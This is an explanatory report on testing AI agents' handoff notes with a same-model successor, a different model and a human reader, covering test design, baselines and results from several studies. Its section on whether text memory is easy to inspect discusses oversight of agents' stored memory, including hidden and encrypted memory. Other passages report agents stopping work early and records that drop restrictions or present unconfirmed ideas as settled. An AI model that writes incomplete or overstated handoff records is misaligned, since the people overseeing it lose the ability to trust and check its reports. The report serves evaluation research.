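# Testing AI agents' handoff notes on three readers: the same model, a different model and a human

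## What handoff notes are and what the three-reader test measures

A handoff record is the text an AI agent leaves so that someone else can continue its work. It may be a page of notes, a summary or a file that the agent updates as it works. The model that produces the record is the writer, and whoever receives it is the reader. The reader is often a fresh copy of the writer's model, but it can also be a different model or a person who has to take over the job or approve it. In the three-reader test, all three receive the same record, and the test compares how well each resumes the task, answers questions about the work and finds errors in the record.

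### Why agents write notes

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a large language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads the task and requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input text. The model then rereads all of the text and requests the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model stops.

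That growing text has to fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at once, including its own answer. Its length is measured in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about 555,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, at the rate the website AI Toolbox reports for recent Claude models.

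Agents still run out of space in the context window. Every file an agent opens and every test log it produces goes into the window, so a job such as moving a large program to a new framework can overflow it. Quality also drops before the window is full. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, which engineers call context rot. This happens partly because every token in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can attend to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and ten times the text makes a hundred times as many. Anthropic expects windows of all sizes to have this problem for the foreseeable future, so it does not treat larger windows as a substitute for notes.

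After the context window fills up or an operator clears it, a new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat quotes Anthropic. The files that the agent changed are still on disk, but the reasons for the changes, the failed attempts and the unconfirmed suspicions are lost unless the agent wrote them down. Information can also be lost when agents divide up a job. A helper agent can use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and, by Anthropic's account, often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

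### The forms a record takes

One form of handoff note is the running summary, or compaction. In the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, when a conversation passes a set length (150,000 tokens by default), the service has the model summarize it, drops the older messages and continues from the summary. The default instruction is to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", so that the model itself can make further progress on the task. The instruction mentions no other reader.

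Structured fields replace free prose with a form. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, used records that organize the relevant facts, commitments, earlier actions and remaining work. An empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence in prose.

A memory file is a document outside the context window that the agent edits while it works. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder for these files, with instructions to check it first and to assume that its context could be reset at any moment. For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the files include a progress log and a feature checklist, which Claude reads at the start of each session. Anthropic reports that Claude also keeps notes when it plays Pokémon, including tallies over thousands of game steps, maps of explored regions, and records of which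 attacks work against which opponents.

After compaction, the same agent keeps working from a shortened history. A context reset instead starts a fresh agent with an empty context window and a structured handoff from the previous one, as an Anthropic engineering post on long-running applications explains. The fresh agent is a same-model successor, an instance of the writer's model that has the record but no memory of the work. Anthropic used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the post's author dropped the resets. A new model release can therefore change what a record is needed for.

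### One record, written twice

Suppose an agent is repairing a web shop whose invoices come out one cent wrong. It stops halfway and leaves this (invented) record:

> inv totals off 1c. rounding → end (invoice.py). tests 41/43, fails = refund x2. tried Decimal everywhere, reverted, broke CSV import. susp tax per line not per order. next: tax.py, rerun refund. legacy_export frozen (acct).

Here is the same record in full sentences, at more than three times the length:

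> Invoice totals are wrong by one cent. invoice.py now rounds once, at the end of the calculation, instead of after every line. With that change, 41 of 43 tests pass, and both failures concern refunds. An earlier attempt to use Python's exact Decimal numbers throughout the program broke CSV import and has been undone. The remaining error may come from tax.py, which seems to calculate tax per line instead of per order, but nobody has checked this yet. The next step is to read tax.py and rerun the refund tests. legacy_export must stay unchanged because the accounting department relies on it.

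A same-model successor would probably expand the terse version much as the writer meant it, because it abbreviates in the same way. But it doesn't remember the work, so it might not know what "frozen (acct)" means. The accountants may need that folder left alone, or the folder may belong to a suspended customer account.

A cross-model reader, meaning any model other than the writer's, has to interpret the same shorthand without all the advantages of a same-model reader. It might take "rounding → end" to mean that the rounding code moved to the bottom of the file. It can check by opening invoice.py, which takes a few extra steps.

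Human readers are the hardest to predict. A programmer who works at the shop may already know why nobody touches legacy_export. An outsider may give up on the terse version and start again from the files. The full version should be easier for both, although a busy reviewer could skim it and miss the clause about nobody having checked the tax theory. These predictions have not been tested.

The longer text also contains a little more information, because whoever expanded "frozen (acct)" had to decide what it meant. Researchers comparing the two styles in an experiment have to account for this, or they will mistake the benefit of extra information for a benefit of full sentences.

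### The grid

Three readers and three tasks make nine cells. Each entry below gives the question that a result in that cell helps to answer.

| Reader | Resume the work | Answer questions | Find errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model successor | Can the writer's own model carry on after a reset? | Which facts can the writer's own model get out of the text? | Does the writer's model catch mistakes made by another copy of itself? |
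| Cross-model reader | Does the record still work after a switch of models? | Which facts come across without the writer's habits of phrasing? | Could a different model serve as a checker? |
| Human | Could a person take over the job? | What does a person understand of the work after reading? | Would a person who inspects the record notice that something is wrong? |

For the last column, the experimenter can add a planted error, a deliberate mistake in the record. For example, the invoice record might list 43 of 43 tests as passing, or omit the line about legacy_export.

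Keeping the columns apart is useful because a reader can do well in one and badly in another. A strong programmer, human or machine, might finish the invoice job from the files and hardly use the record. Li and colleagues found that model rankings change even between two closely related measures. Given structured records, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best of six models at locating the code relevant to a bug, scoring 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1, just ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite at 0.261. At continuing unfinished work, GPT-5.4 came first and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite fifth.

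Comparing rows is harder because a gap between two of them can reflect several causes at once. If a person scores below the same-model successor on the invoice job, the record may suit the successor better, or the successor may just be the better programmer. Readers also differ in how much terseness they tolerate. Much of the work in designing the test goes into separating these causes.

### The claim that text memory is easy to inspect

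The main reason to run this test is that some writers make a safety claim about memory stored as ordinary text, which is that people can check what an agent has learned by reading it. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory, says one strength of text is that people can inspect what an agent has learned, judge whether it is correct and debug failures. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes interpretable memories in its principles for building agent memory safely and suggests that such memories could help people monitor and control agents.

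A handoff note written in English is a big improvement over forms of memory that people can't read directly. An agent could, for example, carry its memory forward as long lists of numbers. Some products already hide the contents of an agent's memory. OpenAI offers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so nobody can test it on a human reader.

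A readable note can still be hard to check. Someone can read "susp tax per line" and not know what the agent believed. Even a reader who understands the full-sentence version can't tell from it that the true figure was 39 tests out of 43. Omissions are worse because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

The visible text may also be only part of what the system has stored. *FORGETMENOT (2026)*, an audit of memory in commercial AI assistants, found that questions about specific personal attributes revealed on average 21.2% more stored memory than the list users can open. Those memories are facts about users, not notes on unfinished work, so the figure is only indirect evidence about handoff notes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents (2025)*, a survey, says that text memory offers "some transparency" but that users and developers lack tools to trace which items a model retrieved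 and how those items influenced its output.

If a same-model successor resumes the invoice job without trouble, we learn only that the writer's model can use the text. Support for the claim has to come from readers who do not share the writer's habits, especially people. Most of it also has to come from the errors column, because the point of inspecting a memory is to catch false or missing statements.

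### Which cells have evidence

No study published by early December 2026 appears to fill all nine cells. The evidence comes from experiments that each fill a few cells, and most of these experiments use models as readers.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied resuming work by having the writer's own model and two other models take over interrupted coding tasks. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the records and gave them to six other models, so they tested only cross-model readers.

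In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents with one life each played small text games with hidden rules, then left a note of at most 300 characters for a successor running on the same model. A separate reader model answered multiple-choice questions about the rules from the note alone. Liu did not ask the successors to look for errors, but comparing each note with the next shows whether errors persisted. For the two strongest models, when one note got a rule wrong, the next note got it right only 16% and 20% of the time, respectively, and repeated the mistake 60% and 49% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a planted error would give, because a successor with only one life may never have met the situation that would expose the mistake. Still, it suggests that errors in a record can persist even when the reader would benefit from correcting them.

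Less prior work covers the human row. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents (2026)* examines whether a person who has not seen an agent's work can understand and use its report, which is close to the question cell. For errors, *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover (2026)* cites a study by Genes and colleagues in which emergency-department staff reviewed AI-written handoff summaries and documented omissions and mischaracterizations, but those summaries were about patients, not an agent's own unfinished task. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language (2026)* gave people and a model the same questions, but about long texts condensed for models, not agents' notes.

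At least one of these experiments could include human readers without being redesigned. Liu notes that people can play the same games through a graphical interface that shows the same screens.

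## Setting up the test: tasks, stopping points and comparison conditions

A three-reader test is fair only if everything except the reader stays the same, including the files, the record, the request and the tools. The experimenter also needs a few comparison conditions, because a reader's score alone doesn't show how much the record contributed.

### The procedure

1. Choose tasks that are long enough to be worth interrupting and whose results a program can check. KC and Budathoki used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software with tests that a correct repair must pass. They kept tasks in the difficulty tiers from 15 minutes to four hours, shuffled them and took the first 75.
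2. Fix the stopping rule before the writer starts. KC and Budathoki stopped at events visible in the log, such as the first edit to the source code, and used every stopping point that their rule produced. Someone who chooses the moments by hand may favor those at which the notes look good.
3. Freeze the state. Save the files, installed software and test data as they stand at the handoff point, and restore that copy for every reader. In the invoice job, this includes the half-finished repair. Take the record itself out of the folder, or readers in the no-record baseline will find it there.
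4. Collect the record and leave its mistakes in. The writer must not see the later questions or tests, because it could copy the answers into its notes. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, stored past web page visits as memories and showed the writing model nothing except the visit. They also broke each of their safeguards on purpose to confirm that the leak checks worked.
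5. Give every reader the same text, task request and tools. For models, put the record in the same place in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues moved a memory to another position and changed nothing else, the answer changed in 8 of 12 pilot cases. In a larger run, the move changed 10% of their verdicts on whether a memory had helped, hurt or done nothing.
6. Start every run with a fresh reader. Anyone who has seen the record can no longer serve as a no-record baseline for that task.

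A person and a model have "the same tools" if both can open the same files and run the same tests, even if the person uses an ordinary editor and the model sends typed commands.

### What each comparison condition rules out

| Condition | What the reader gets besides the task and the frozen state | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No-record baseline | Nothing | The files were enough without the record |
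| Full-history condition | The complete log of the earlier work | The earlier work never uncovered what the reader needed |
| Reference note | A note by someone who knows the answer | No note of this length could have helped this reader |
| Irrelevant note | Text of equal length about something else | Any extra text would have had the same effect |

The no-record baseline should use the same request as the other conditions, without the record. KC and Budathoki began every prompt, including the one without notes, by telling the successor that the repository already contained a previous agent's work, which might be finished, partly finished or wrong. Otherwise, successors with notes would also have had the advantage of knowing that another agent had already worked on the repository.

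The full-history condition helps show whether information was lost in writing the handoff note. If a reader succeeds with the full log but fails with the note, the note probably left out or obscured something useful. If the reader fails with both, the writer may never have found the missing fact, or the task may be too hard for that reader. Liu's results suggest that a fresh agent can use a log about as well as the agent that produced it. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most by relying on notes, fresh agents with the log of all earlier lives averaged 4.29 out of 5 in the later lives, compared with 4.24 for a single agent that had played every life.

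A log is not always the best source, though. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the median opening prompt was 87,000 characters long with the raw log and about 10,000 with notes, and some successors spent effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence. A person would need about an hour to read that much ordinary prose. A human reader might do worse with the full history than with a good record, so the experimenter shouldn't assume that every reader performs best with the full history.

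A reference note sets a different kind of upper benchmark, and it needs testing too. Liu wrote one for each game, and several that stated every rule failed a trial with a model until Liu reworded them, so evidently a reader can't always act on a complete note.

A reference note that works for one model may also do little for another. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of 111 coding tasks, pairs each task with lessons from earlier work in the same repository. The researchers selected the lessons that helped one model most, and these raised its success rate from 43.2% to 78.6%. The same lessons raised five other models' success rates by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and none of these gains was clearly distinguishable from zero. Part of the first model's gain was probably luck, because the researchers picked the lessons with the best results from only four runs per condition. In a three-reader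 test, each reader should therefore try the reference note in new runs before anyone uses it as a standard.

The irrelevant note is the easiest condition to leave out, but without it, testers could credit a note's content with an effect that irrelevant text can also produce. Besides the real lessons, *VibeMemBench* gave three of its models a short passage about dumplings, the weather and a cat on a sofa. The passage did not help any of them solve more tasks, but two of them took fewer steps with it.

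| Model | Steps with no memory | Steps with the real lesson | Steps with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.3 | 47.6 | 47.1 |
| GLM-5 | 77.1 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 56.0 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

GLM-5 took 10.9 fewer steps with the lessons than with no record, but it also took 7.8 fewer with the irrelevant passage. With only a no-record baseline, an experimenter would have credited the lessons with the entire reduction. The researchers give no error margins for the steps, so some of this may be noise. They also didn't match the passage to the lessons in length.

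*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which examines which news outlets AI agents cite, used a memory about a houseplant for the same purpose. Across six models, the memory had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes. Two individual models seemed to respond to it, with p-values of about 0.02, but with six models and five outcomes, chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05.

For handoff records, the best irrelevant note is probably a real record from another task, trimmed or chosen to match in length. Shuffling the records among the tasks produces these notes in the writer's usual style. For example, the invoice reader might get equally terse notes about a parcel-tracking page. An irrelevant note can mislead a reader that tries to follow it, so a low score with one doesn't prove that the real record was good. Single runs will also vary. When Yang and colleagues paired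 memories with random questions, the memory turned 11.8% of wrong answers into right ones and 14.5% of right answers into wrong ones. A few of those memories happened to contain the answer, but most of these changes had nothing to do with useful content. The comparison should therefore use averages over many tasks.

### When the record makes no difference

Even with all these conditions in place, a test can fail because readers don't need the record, as happened in the first run of the Handover benchmark. Pandey's *Handover* describes a format for notes between coding agents and a benchmark for testing it. The benchmark's repositories contain traps that a newcomer could plausibly fall into: a reverted change that looks worth making again, an approach that an earlier agent tried and abandoned, and a next step that is easy to guess wrong.

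In the first run, the agents in every condition avoided every trap, including those in the control, which got no document. Pandey had left comments in the source code, such as a warning not to add the reverted change back, so every agent could read the answer there. Pandey writes that the run therefore measured nothing.

After Pandey fixed this, the conditions differed on one of the three traps. The agent with the Handover document avoided reintroducing an old pricing bug, while the agents with a misleading summary or no document did not. Pandey ran one scenario with one trial per condition and calls the result a pilot, so it is weak evidence for the format. The first run is more useful to anyone designing a test, because it shows that without the empty control, the document's perfect score would have looked like a success.

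Files can also make a record redundant without such an obvious giveaway. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested the instruction files that developers add to software projects for coding agents. When models wrote these files from the same repository the agent would later use, the average success rate fell slightly on two sets of tasks, by 0.5% and 2%, which is well within chance, and the cost rose by 20% and 23%. A handoff record can do better because its writer has also seen failed attempts and test results that the files don't record. The facts the test depends on should come from that experience. Before the test, the experimenter should check that these facts don't appear anywhere in the frozen state, including code comments, test names and the history of changes.

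Easy tasks cause the same problem. In 42% of *VibeMemBench*'s comparisons of existing memory systems with no memory, the model solved the task in all four runs without memory, so a memory could only lower its score. KC and Budathoki found that the repository already passed the official tests at 61 of their 181 handoff points, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. *Memory Tax* (2026) ran simple baselines on a range of memory benchmarks and found that some of the benchmarks leave elaborate memory systems little room to improve on a basic search.

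The record may affect how readers work even if it doesn't affect whether they finish. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness from general instruction files in three Python projects, but one way of supplying them reduced wasted runs of the full test suite, which a count of finished tasks alone would not have shown.

In some tasks, the files should contain the right answer. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) uses two sets of tasks. In one, the agent can't succeed without a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline, so the tasks can show how much a memory helps. In the other, a tool always returns the correct value, such as a calendar entry that puts the meeting in Room B, even when the agent's memory is out of date. An agent without any memory gets these tasks right, so any drop in its score with a memory measures harm. For the three-reader test, the first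 kind of task suits the resuming and question columns, and the second suits planted errors that a careful reader could catch by checking the files.

### Checks to run before the main test

The experimenter should first screen each task. For *DolphinBench*, a benchmark from the memory company Mem0, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) ran an agent on each candidate task twice with the relevant history and twice without it. They kept a task only if both runs with the history passed and both runs without it failed, and they inspected the failures to check that missing information had caused them. In one task, the user asks for a small latte for pickup and mentions being out early. The agent has to remember that the user goes to Blue Bottle on early mornings, and nothing in the request hints that the user has a preference.

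With only two runs per condition, a task can qualify by chance. If the history makes no difference to a task and the agent passes it half the time, the chance of two passes with the history and two failures without it is (1/2)⁴, so one such task in 16 would qualify. Liu's rule, which required at least eight successes in ten with the reference note and at most two in ten without a note, would admit about one in 330.

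Even after screening, every reader needs its own baseline, because a task that one model can't do without the record may be easy for another model, or for a person who knows the subject. Screening also limits the results to tasks where notes matter, so they can't show how often notes matter in ordinary work.

Three further checks apply to the whole set-up. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, ran all three before their main experiment and caught four bugs:

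- Remove the record. Scores should fall. If they don't, the answer is somewhere in the files or the task is too easy.
- Supply the missing evidence, for instance by pasting in the log entry that contains it. Scores should rise. If they don't, the scoring may be faulty or the reader may be unable to use the fact.
- Corrupt the record in stages, with one false statement and then several. Scores should fall further at each stage. If they stay level, readers are probably ignoring the record.

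For the invoice job, a suitable question is which folder must stay unchanged. A reader with no record should do badly on it. The question should become easy to answer once the line about legacy_export is restored to the record. If that line names another folder, a reader who trusts the record should get the answer wrong.

Goyal and Ray also required every type of question to show an effect of at least 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best and worst conditions. A smaller gap would leave little room for differences between readers. They planned the study with 12 practice histories, which they excluded from the results, and saved their main hypotheses in a signed, dated version of the project before collecting the main data. Experimenters running a three-reader test should do the same, because once they have seen the scores, they can easily find a reason to drop an inconvenient task.

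### Choices that change what the test measures

Real tasks are closest to the situations that matter, but nobody has a complete list of what the writer knew, so when a fact is missing from the record, the experimenter often can't tell whether the writer left it out or never found it. A model may also remember a well-known project from its training data. Synthetic tasks avoid both problems. Goyal and Ray used random codes as answers, and Liu gave the things in the games made-up names. But Liu does not claim that losses of the same size would occur in real software work. A reasonable plan is to debug the set-up on synthetic tasks and run the main test on real ones, with a few known facts planted in the writer's experience.

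Length limits involve a similar compromise. KC and Budathoki capped the model-written text at 1,600 tokens, and Liu's standard limit was 300 characters. A cap makes records easier to compare, but it also forces writers to be terse, which is one of the things this test examines. The limit can have a large effect. On the ten games described above, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 out of 5 when inherited notes were limited to 300 characters, 3.83 at 1,500 and 3.65 at 3,000. To study the notes agents normally leave, the experimenter should let the writer choose the length and report it. If a cap is necessary, the experimenter can use pilot runs to find where extra space stops helping.

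The experimenter also has to decide what to tell the writer about its audience. Liu asked for a note "for the next player", while Anthropic's default compaction instruction names no other reader. A writer that expects a person may explain its abbreviations, so naming a human reader tests how well it can write for people when asked, while leaving the reader out tests what people will find in an ordinary memory file. The second is the better test of the claim that text memory is easy to inspect. An experimenter with enough time can collect both versions at the same handoff point and give both to all three readers. Giving each reader only the version written for it would break the rule that everyone gets the same text. How much the named audience matters is unclear, because Liu tried several other changes to the request, such as asking for a revision of the previous note, and found they had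 little effect, but never changed the audience.

Readers may also behave differently if they know who wrote the notes. A model might trust notes more if it is told that a copy of itself wrote them, while a person might trust them less if told that a machine did. The simplest solution is to give every reader the same neutral sentence, such as "These notes are from whoever worked on this before", and to test the effect of naming the writer separately. Warnings can also change how readers treat the notes. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the notes as history, "not ground truth", and to verify important claims. That advice is sensible for an agent at work, but in a test with planted errors it would prompt readers to look for mistakes they might otherwise miss.

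## Measuring how well each reader resumes the task

The simplest way to fill the first column of the grid is to count the tasks each reader finishes. But a handoff record often changes that count very little, even when it saves the reader a lot of work, so the experimenter should log every run in enough detail to measure five outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Example from the invoice job |
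|---|---|---|
| Task solved | Run tests that neither the writer nor the reader has seen | Totals are right on new invoices |
| Effort | Count steps, tokens and time | The reader opens 20 files before it gets to tax.py |
| Finished work repeated | Compare the reader's actions with the writer's log | The reader tries Decimal everywhere again |
| Finished work undone | Recheck whatever already worked at the handoff point | One of the 41 passing tests now fails |
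| Earlier decisions respected | Check the result against a list made before the run | legacy_export is unchanged |

The list of earlier decisions should come from the original request and the writer's log, because the record may omit some of them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), for example, examines handoffs in which a summary drops a restriction or turns a firm stop into a caveat. If a reader breaks a restriction that the record omitted, the failure counts against the record rather than the reader.

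### Why success alone misses most of the effect

Rediscovery is the extra work a reader does to reconstruct what the writer already knew. In the invoice job, it would include the steps the reader takes to find out that Decimal breaks CSV import. A capable reader can often do this work and still finish the task, so its success rate may be the same with a good record as with none.

Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured this effect directly. (This is not the Liu who ran the text games.) Agents had 24 turns to complete ten interdependent tasks in a simulated project. Three of their tools looked up information and a fourth carried out a task, so Liu could count lookups and task attempts separately. Some agents kept the whole history of the run, while others kept only the most recent fifth. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the tasks with the full history and 85% with the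 shortened one, a difference well within chance, so the success rate alone would have shown no harm from the deletion. But its lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per run, while its attempts to carry out tasks stayed about the same.

Liu made six comparisons of this kind, with three models and two versions of the project. Lookups rose in all six, and the rise was statistically significant in five. None of the six showed a statistically significant change in completion. But when Liu cut the history to a tenth, completion fell clearly for one DeepSeek model, from 83% to 66%, probably because lookups used up too many of the 24 turns.

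Shortening a history doesn't always cause this problem. When Liu replaced the deleted messages with a list of the facts they contained, within the same length limit, the DeepSeek model made 19.5 lookups, about as many as with the full history. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents can simply look at things again, shortening the history didn't increase lookups. A good task for the three-reader test is therefore one where recovering the writer's knowledge takes real work.

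A reader that has to rediscover what the first agent already knew uses extra steps, and a tight step limit can turn that extra effort into failure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, set a very tight limit. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped a successful run of each partway and had each of twelve models condense the history to about a tenth of its length. The successor then got only as many steps as the original run had taken to finish from that point. Successors finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5, the best writer, had condensed the history. Some of the failures probably come from the limit itself, because even a perfectly informed successor fails if it needs one more step than the original run did. A three-reader test works better with a generous limit that the readers don't know about. The experimenter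 can then use the logs to calculate how many readers would have finished under a stricter one.

How a run fails can also hint at what is wrong with the record. Among the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, successors repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the record had omitted something critical. The record presented an unconfirmed idea as settled in 56.7% of the failed runs that stopped too early and in 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. These are only correlations, but they suggest that omissions lead readers to repeat work and that unconfirmed ideas presented as settled lead them to stop too soon.

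Effort also needs more than one measure. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared 65 ways of shortening an agent's history in nearly 35,000 runs. On a set of command-line tasks, some of these methods cut a Qwen model's token use to about a third of what it was with the full history, but took 20% to 80% longer. Shorter prompts can make each call faster, but the agent may need more calls, and writing summaries takes time too. Cost needs its own measure because providers charge much less for text they have just processed in an earlier request, and an agent that keeps rewriting its history loses that discount.

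Success needs to be compared task by task because totals can miss changes in which tasks the model solves. In the same experiment, the Qwen model solved 53 of 100 coding tasks with the full history and 52 with one method. With that method, it solved seven tasks it had failed with the full history and failed eight it had solved.

Success rates are least informative when almost every reader fails. In Liu's text games, the four weaker models seldom reached the goal with either inherited notes or their full history, but five progress marks still showed that they did worse with the notes. The invoice job could use a similar scale that gives some credit for finding the tax error, even if the reader never fixes it.

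### How much work the notes saved

KC and Budathoki designed their experiment to measure the effort spent on rediscovery, which they call handoff debt. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, began each of the 75 coding tasks. The researchers stopped its work at up to three points: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after the first edit following a failed test. The first two rules gave 75 handoff points each, and the third gave 31 because most runs contained no such edit, for a total of 181.

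At every handoff point, each successor started from the same files in four conditions:

- No record, only the files.
- The complete log of the earlier work.
- A free-form summary by the writer's model.
- Structured notes. Software filled in some fields, such as the changed files and the latest test result, and the writer's model filled in others, such as remaining doubts and the recommended next step.

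The successors were a fresh copy of Qwen and two other open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Each did 724 runs, for a total of 2,172. KC and Budathoki measured effort in events, counting every action by the model and every result from a tool. They also counted prompt tokens, which include all the text the model rereads at each call.

| Reader | Record | Tasks solved | Median events | Prompt tokens |
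|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (same model) | None | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| Qwen (same model) | Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Qwen (same model) | Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Qwen (same model) | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | None | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| Gemma | Full log | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| Gemma | Summary | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
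| Devstral | None | 34.3% | 175 | 3,940,000 |
| Devstral | Full log | 49.2% | 73 | 1,660,000 |
| Devstral | Summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2,300,000 |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2,300,000 |

With either kind of notes, median events fell by 20% to 46% and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. The share of tasks solved rose by only 1.1 to 10.5 percentage points. KC and Budathoki also compared each run with the run that had no record at the same handoff point, which gives these 95% confidence intervals:

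| Reader | Record | Change in events | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Full log | −50% to −42% | +1.1 to +11.0 |
| Qwen | Summary | −38% to −28% | 0.0 to +9.9 |
| Qwen | Structured notes | −34% to −24% | −0.6 to +9.4 |
| Gemma | Full log | −47% to −33% | +1.1 to +12.2 |
| Gemma | Summary | −25% to −8% | −3.9 to +6.6 |
| Gemma | Structured notes | −18% to −1% | −3.3 to +5.5 |
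| Devstral | Full log | −45% to −22% | +8.8 to +21.0 |
| Devstral | Summary | −28% to −15% | +3.3 to +15.5 |
| Devstral | Structured notes | −28% to −17% | +5.0 to +16.0 |

The intervals for events describe the reduction within matched pairs of runs, which can differ from the change between two medians. This is why Qwen's median can fall by 59% with the full log even though the interval is 42% to 50%.

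All nine intervals for events lie below zero, so the saving in effort is well established for these models. The evidence on success is weaker. Neither kind of notes produced a statistically significant gain for Qwen or Gemma. KC and Budathoki also did not correct for nine comparisons. The simplest correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, leaves only Devstral's three gains significant. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they treat the 181 handoff points as independent although they come from 75 tasks.

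In a smaller check, KC and Budathoki had Qwen take over at 40 of the handoff points three times in each condition. Its median number of events again fell by 43% to 59%, so the saving in effort is unlikely to have been luck.

The solved rate also mixes two kinds of success: completing the repair at the 110 handoff points where it was unfinished, and leaving it intact at the 61 where it already worked. At the other ten, the writer had broken something that worked before. Devstral broke 14 of the 61 working repairs without a record but only one with the summary. That difference of 13 accounts for most of the 17 extra tasks it solved with the summary. Devstral completed 15 of the unfinished repairs without a record and 18 with the summary, while Gemma completed 19 and 17. The summary therefore helped Devstral mainly by keeping it from breaking working repairs, which is a good reason to record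 such breakage separately.

The handoff point also affects how well readers resume the task. Readers without a record worked hardest when they took over after the writer had responded to a failed test, with a median of 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. At that point the files show what the writer changed, but not which test failed or why the writer made the change. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues stopped coding tasks a quarter of the way through, successors finished 66.7% of them with the files alone and 64.0% with a record. At three-quarters, the record raised the figure from 71.9% to 86.1%. If an experimenter stops the writer too early, there may be little to hand over.

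### Whether notes help the writer's own model most

Qwen read notes by another copy of itself, so its large savings could mean that models understand their own notes best. In a second check that helps to test this, KC and Budathoki had Qwen, Gemma and Devstral each begin the 75 tasks, then gave every handoff point to all three models as readers. The check covered nine writer-reader pairs, 510 handoff points and 6,120 runs. In all nine pairs, readers with the full log needed a lower median number of events than readers with the files alone, and readers with notes kept much of that saving.

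Readers can be compared by their recovered share, which is a reader's gain from the record divided by its gain from a fuller source, here the log. Qwen's median fell from 99 events to 53 with its own model's summaries and to 41 with the log, so its recovered share is 46/58, or 79%. With the same summaries, Gemma's share is 57% and Devstral's is 51%. On these figures alone, same-model successors seem to have a clear advantage.

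The results for Devstral as a reader point the other way. Its recovered share was 51% with summaries by Qwen, 46% with summaries by Gemma and 51% with its own summaries. With structured notes, its own were the least useful of the three, at 46%. Qwen may simply be better than Devstral at using notes, whoever wrote them. These shares are rough, because they come from medians without error margins and each writer left different half-finished files, but they show why one same-model pair can't settle the question.

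KC and Budathoki conclude that no format ranks first for every reader. In the main runs, all three readers had the highest solved rate and the fewest events with the full log. Gemma and Devstral also used the fewest prompt tokens with the log, but Qwen used the fewest with summaries. On the unfinished repairs, Gemma and Devstral did best with the log and Qwen did best with summaries, though Qwen's margin was a single task. Qwen and Gemma solved slightly more tasks with summaries than with structured notes, while Devstral solved slightly more with structured notes.

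Two tasks show how this can happen. In one, Qwen succeeded only with the structured notes, which listed the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the writer's partial fix. In the other, it succeeded with the log and the summary but failed with the structured notes, which didn't make clear whether the tests had passed. Each result comes from a single run, so it may be partly due to chance.

### Finding the evidence and continuing the work

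Unlike counts of events, checks of individual requirements show which parts of the work a reader gets wrong. Li and colleagues used such checks in their benchmark, HSC-Bench, which has 1,039 tasks divided into two parts. GPT-5 did the earlier work in both parts.

The first part uses 300 tasks to test whether a reader can locate the code relevant to a bug. GPT-5 hands off each task after ten actions, and the reader then names the files and lines it considers relevant. The score combines the share of named lines that are relevant with the share of relevant lines that the reader named.

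The other 739 tasks test whether the reader can continue, and a fixed list of yes-or-no criteria applies to each:

- In 205 conversation tasks, the user has made some choices and then changes other facts, such as the region for a project. The reader must report the current state correctly. There are 17 criteria.
- In 386 tool tasks, the reader handles a customer's order after GPT-5 may already have updated the address. There are ten criteria, including whether the reader reports the update and avoids doing it again.
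- In 148 file-work tasks, the reader keeps a progress report on unfinished code, with test results, rejected attempts and files that must not change. There are eight criteria.

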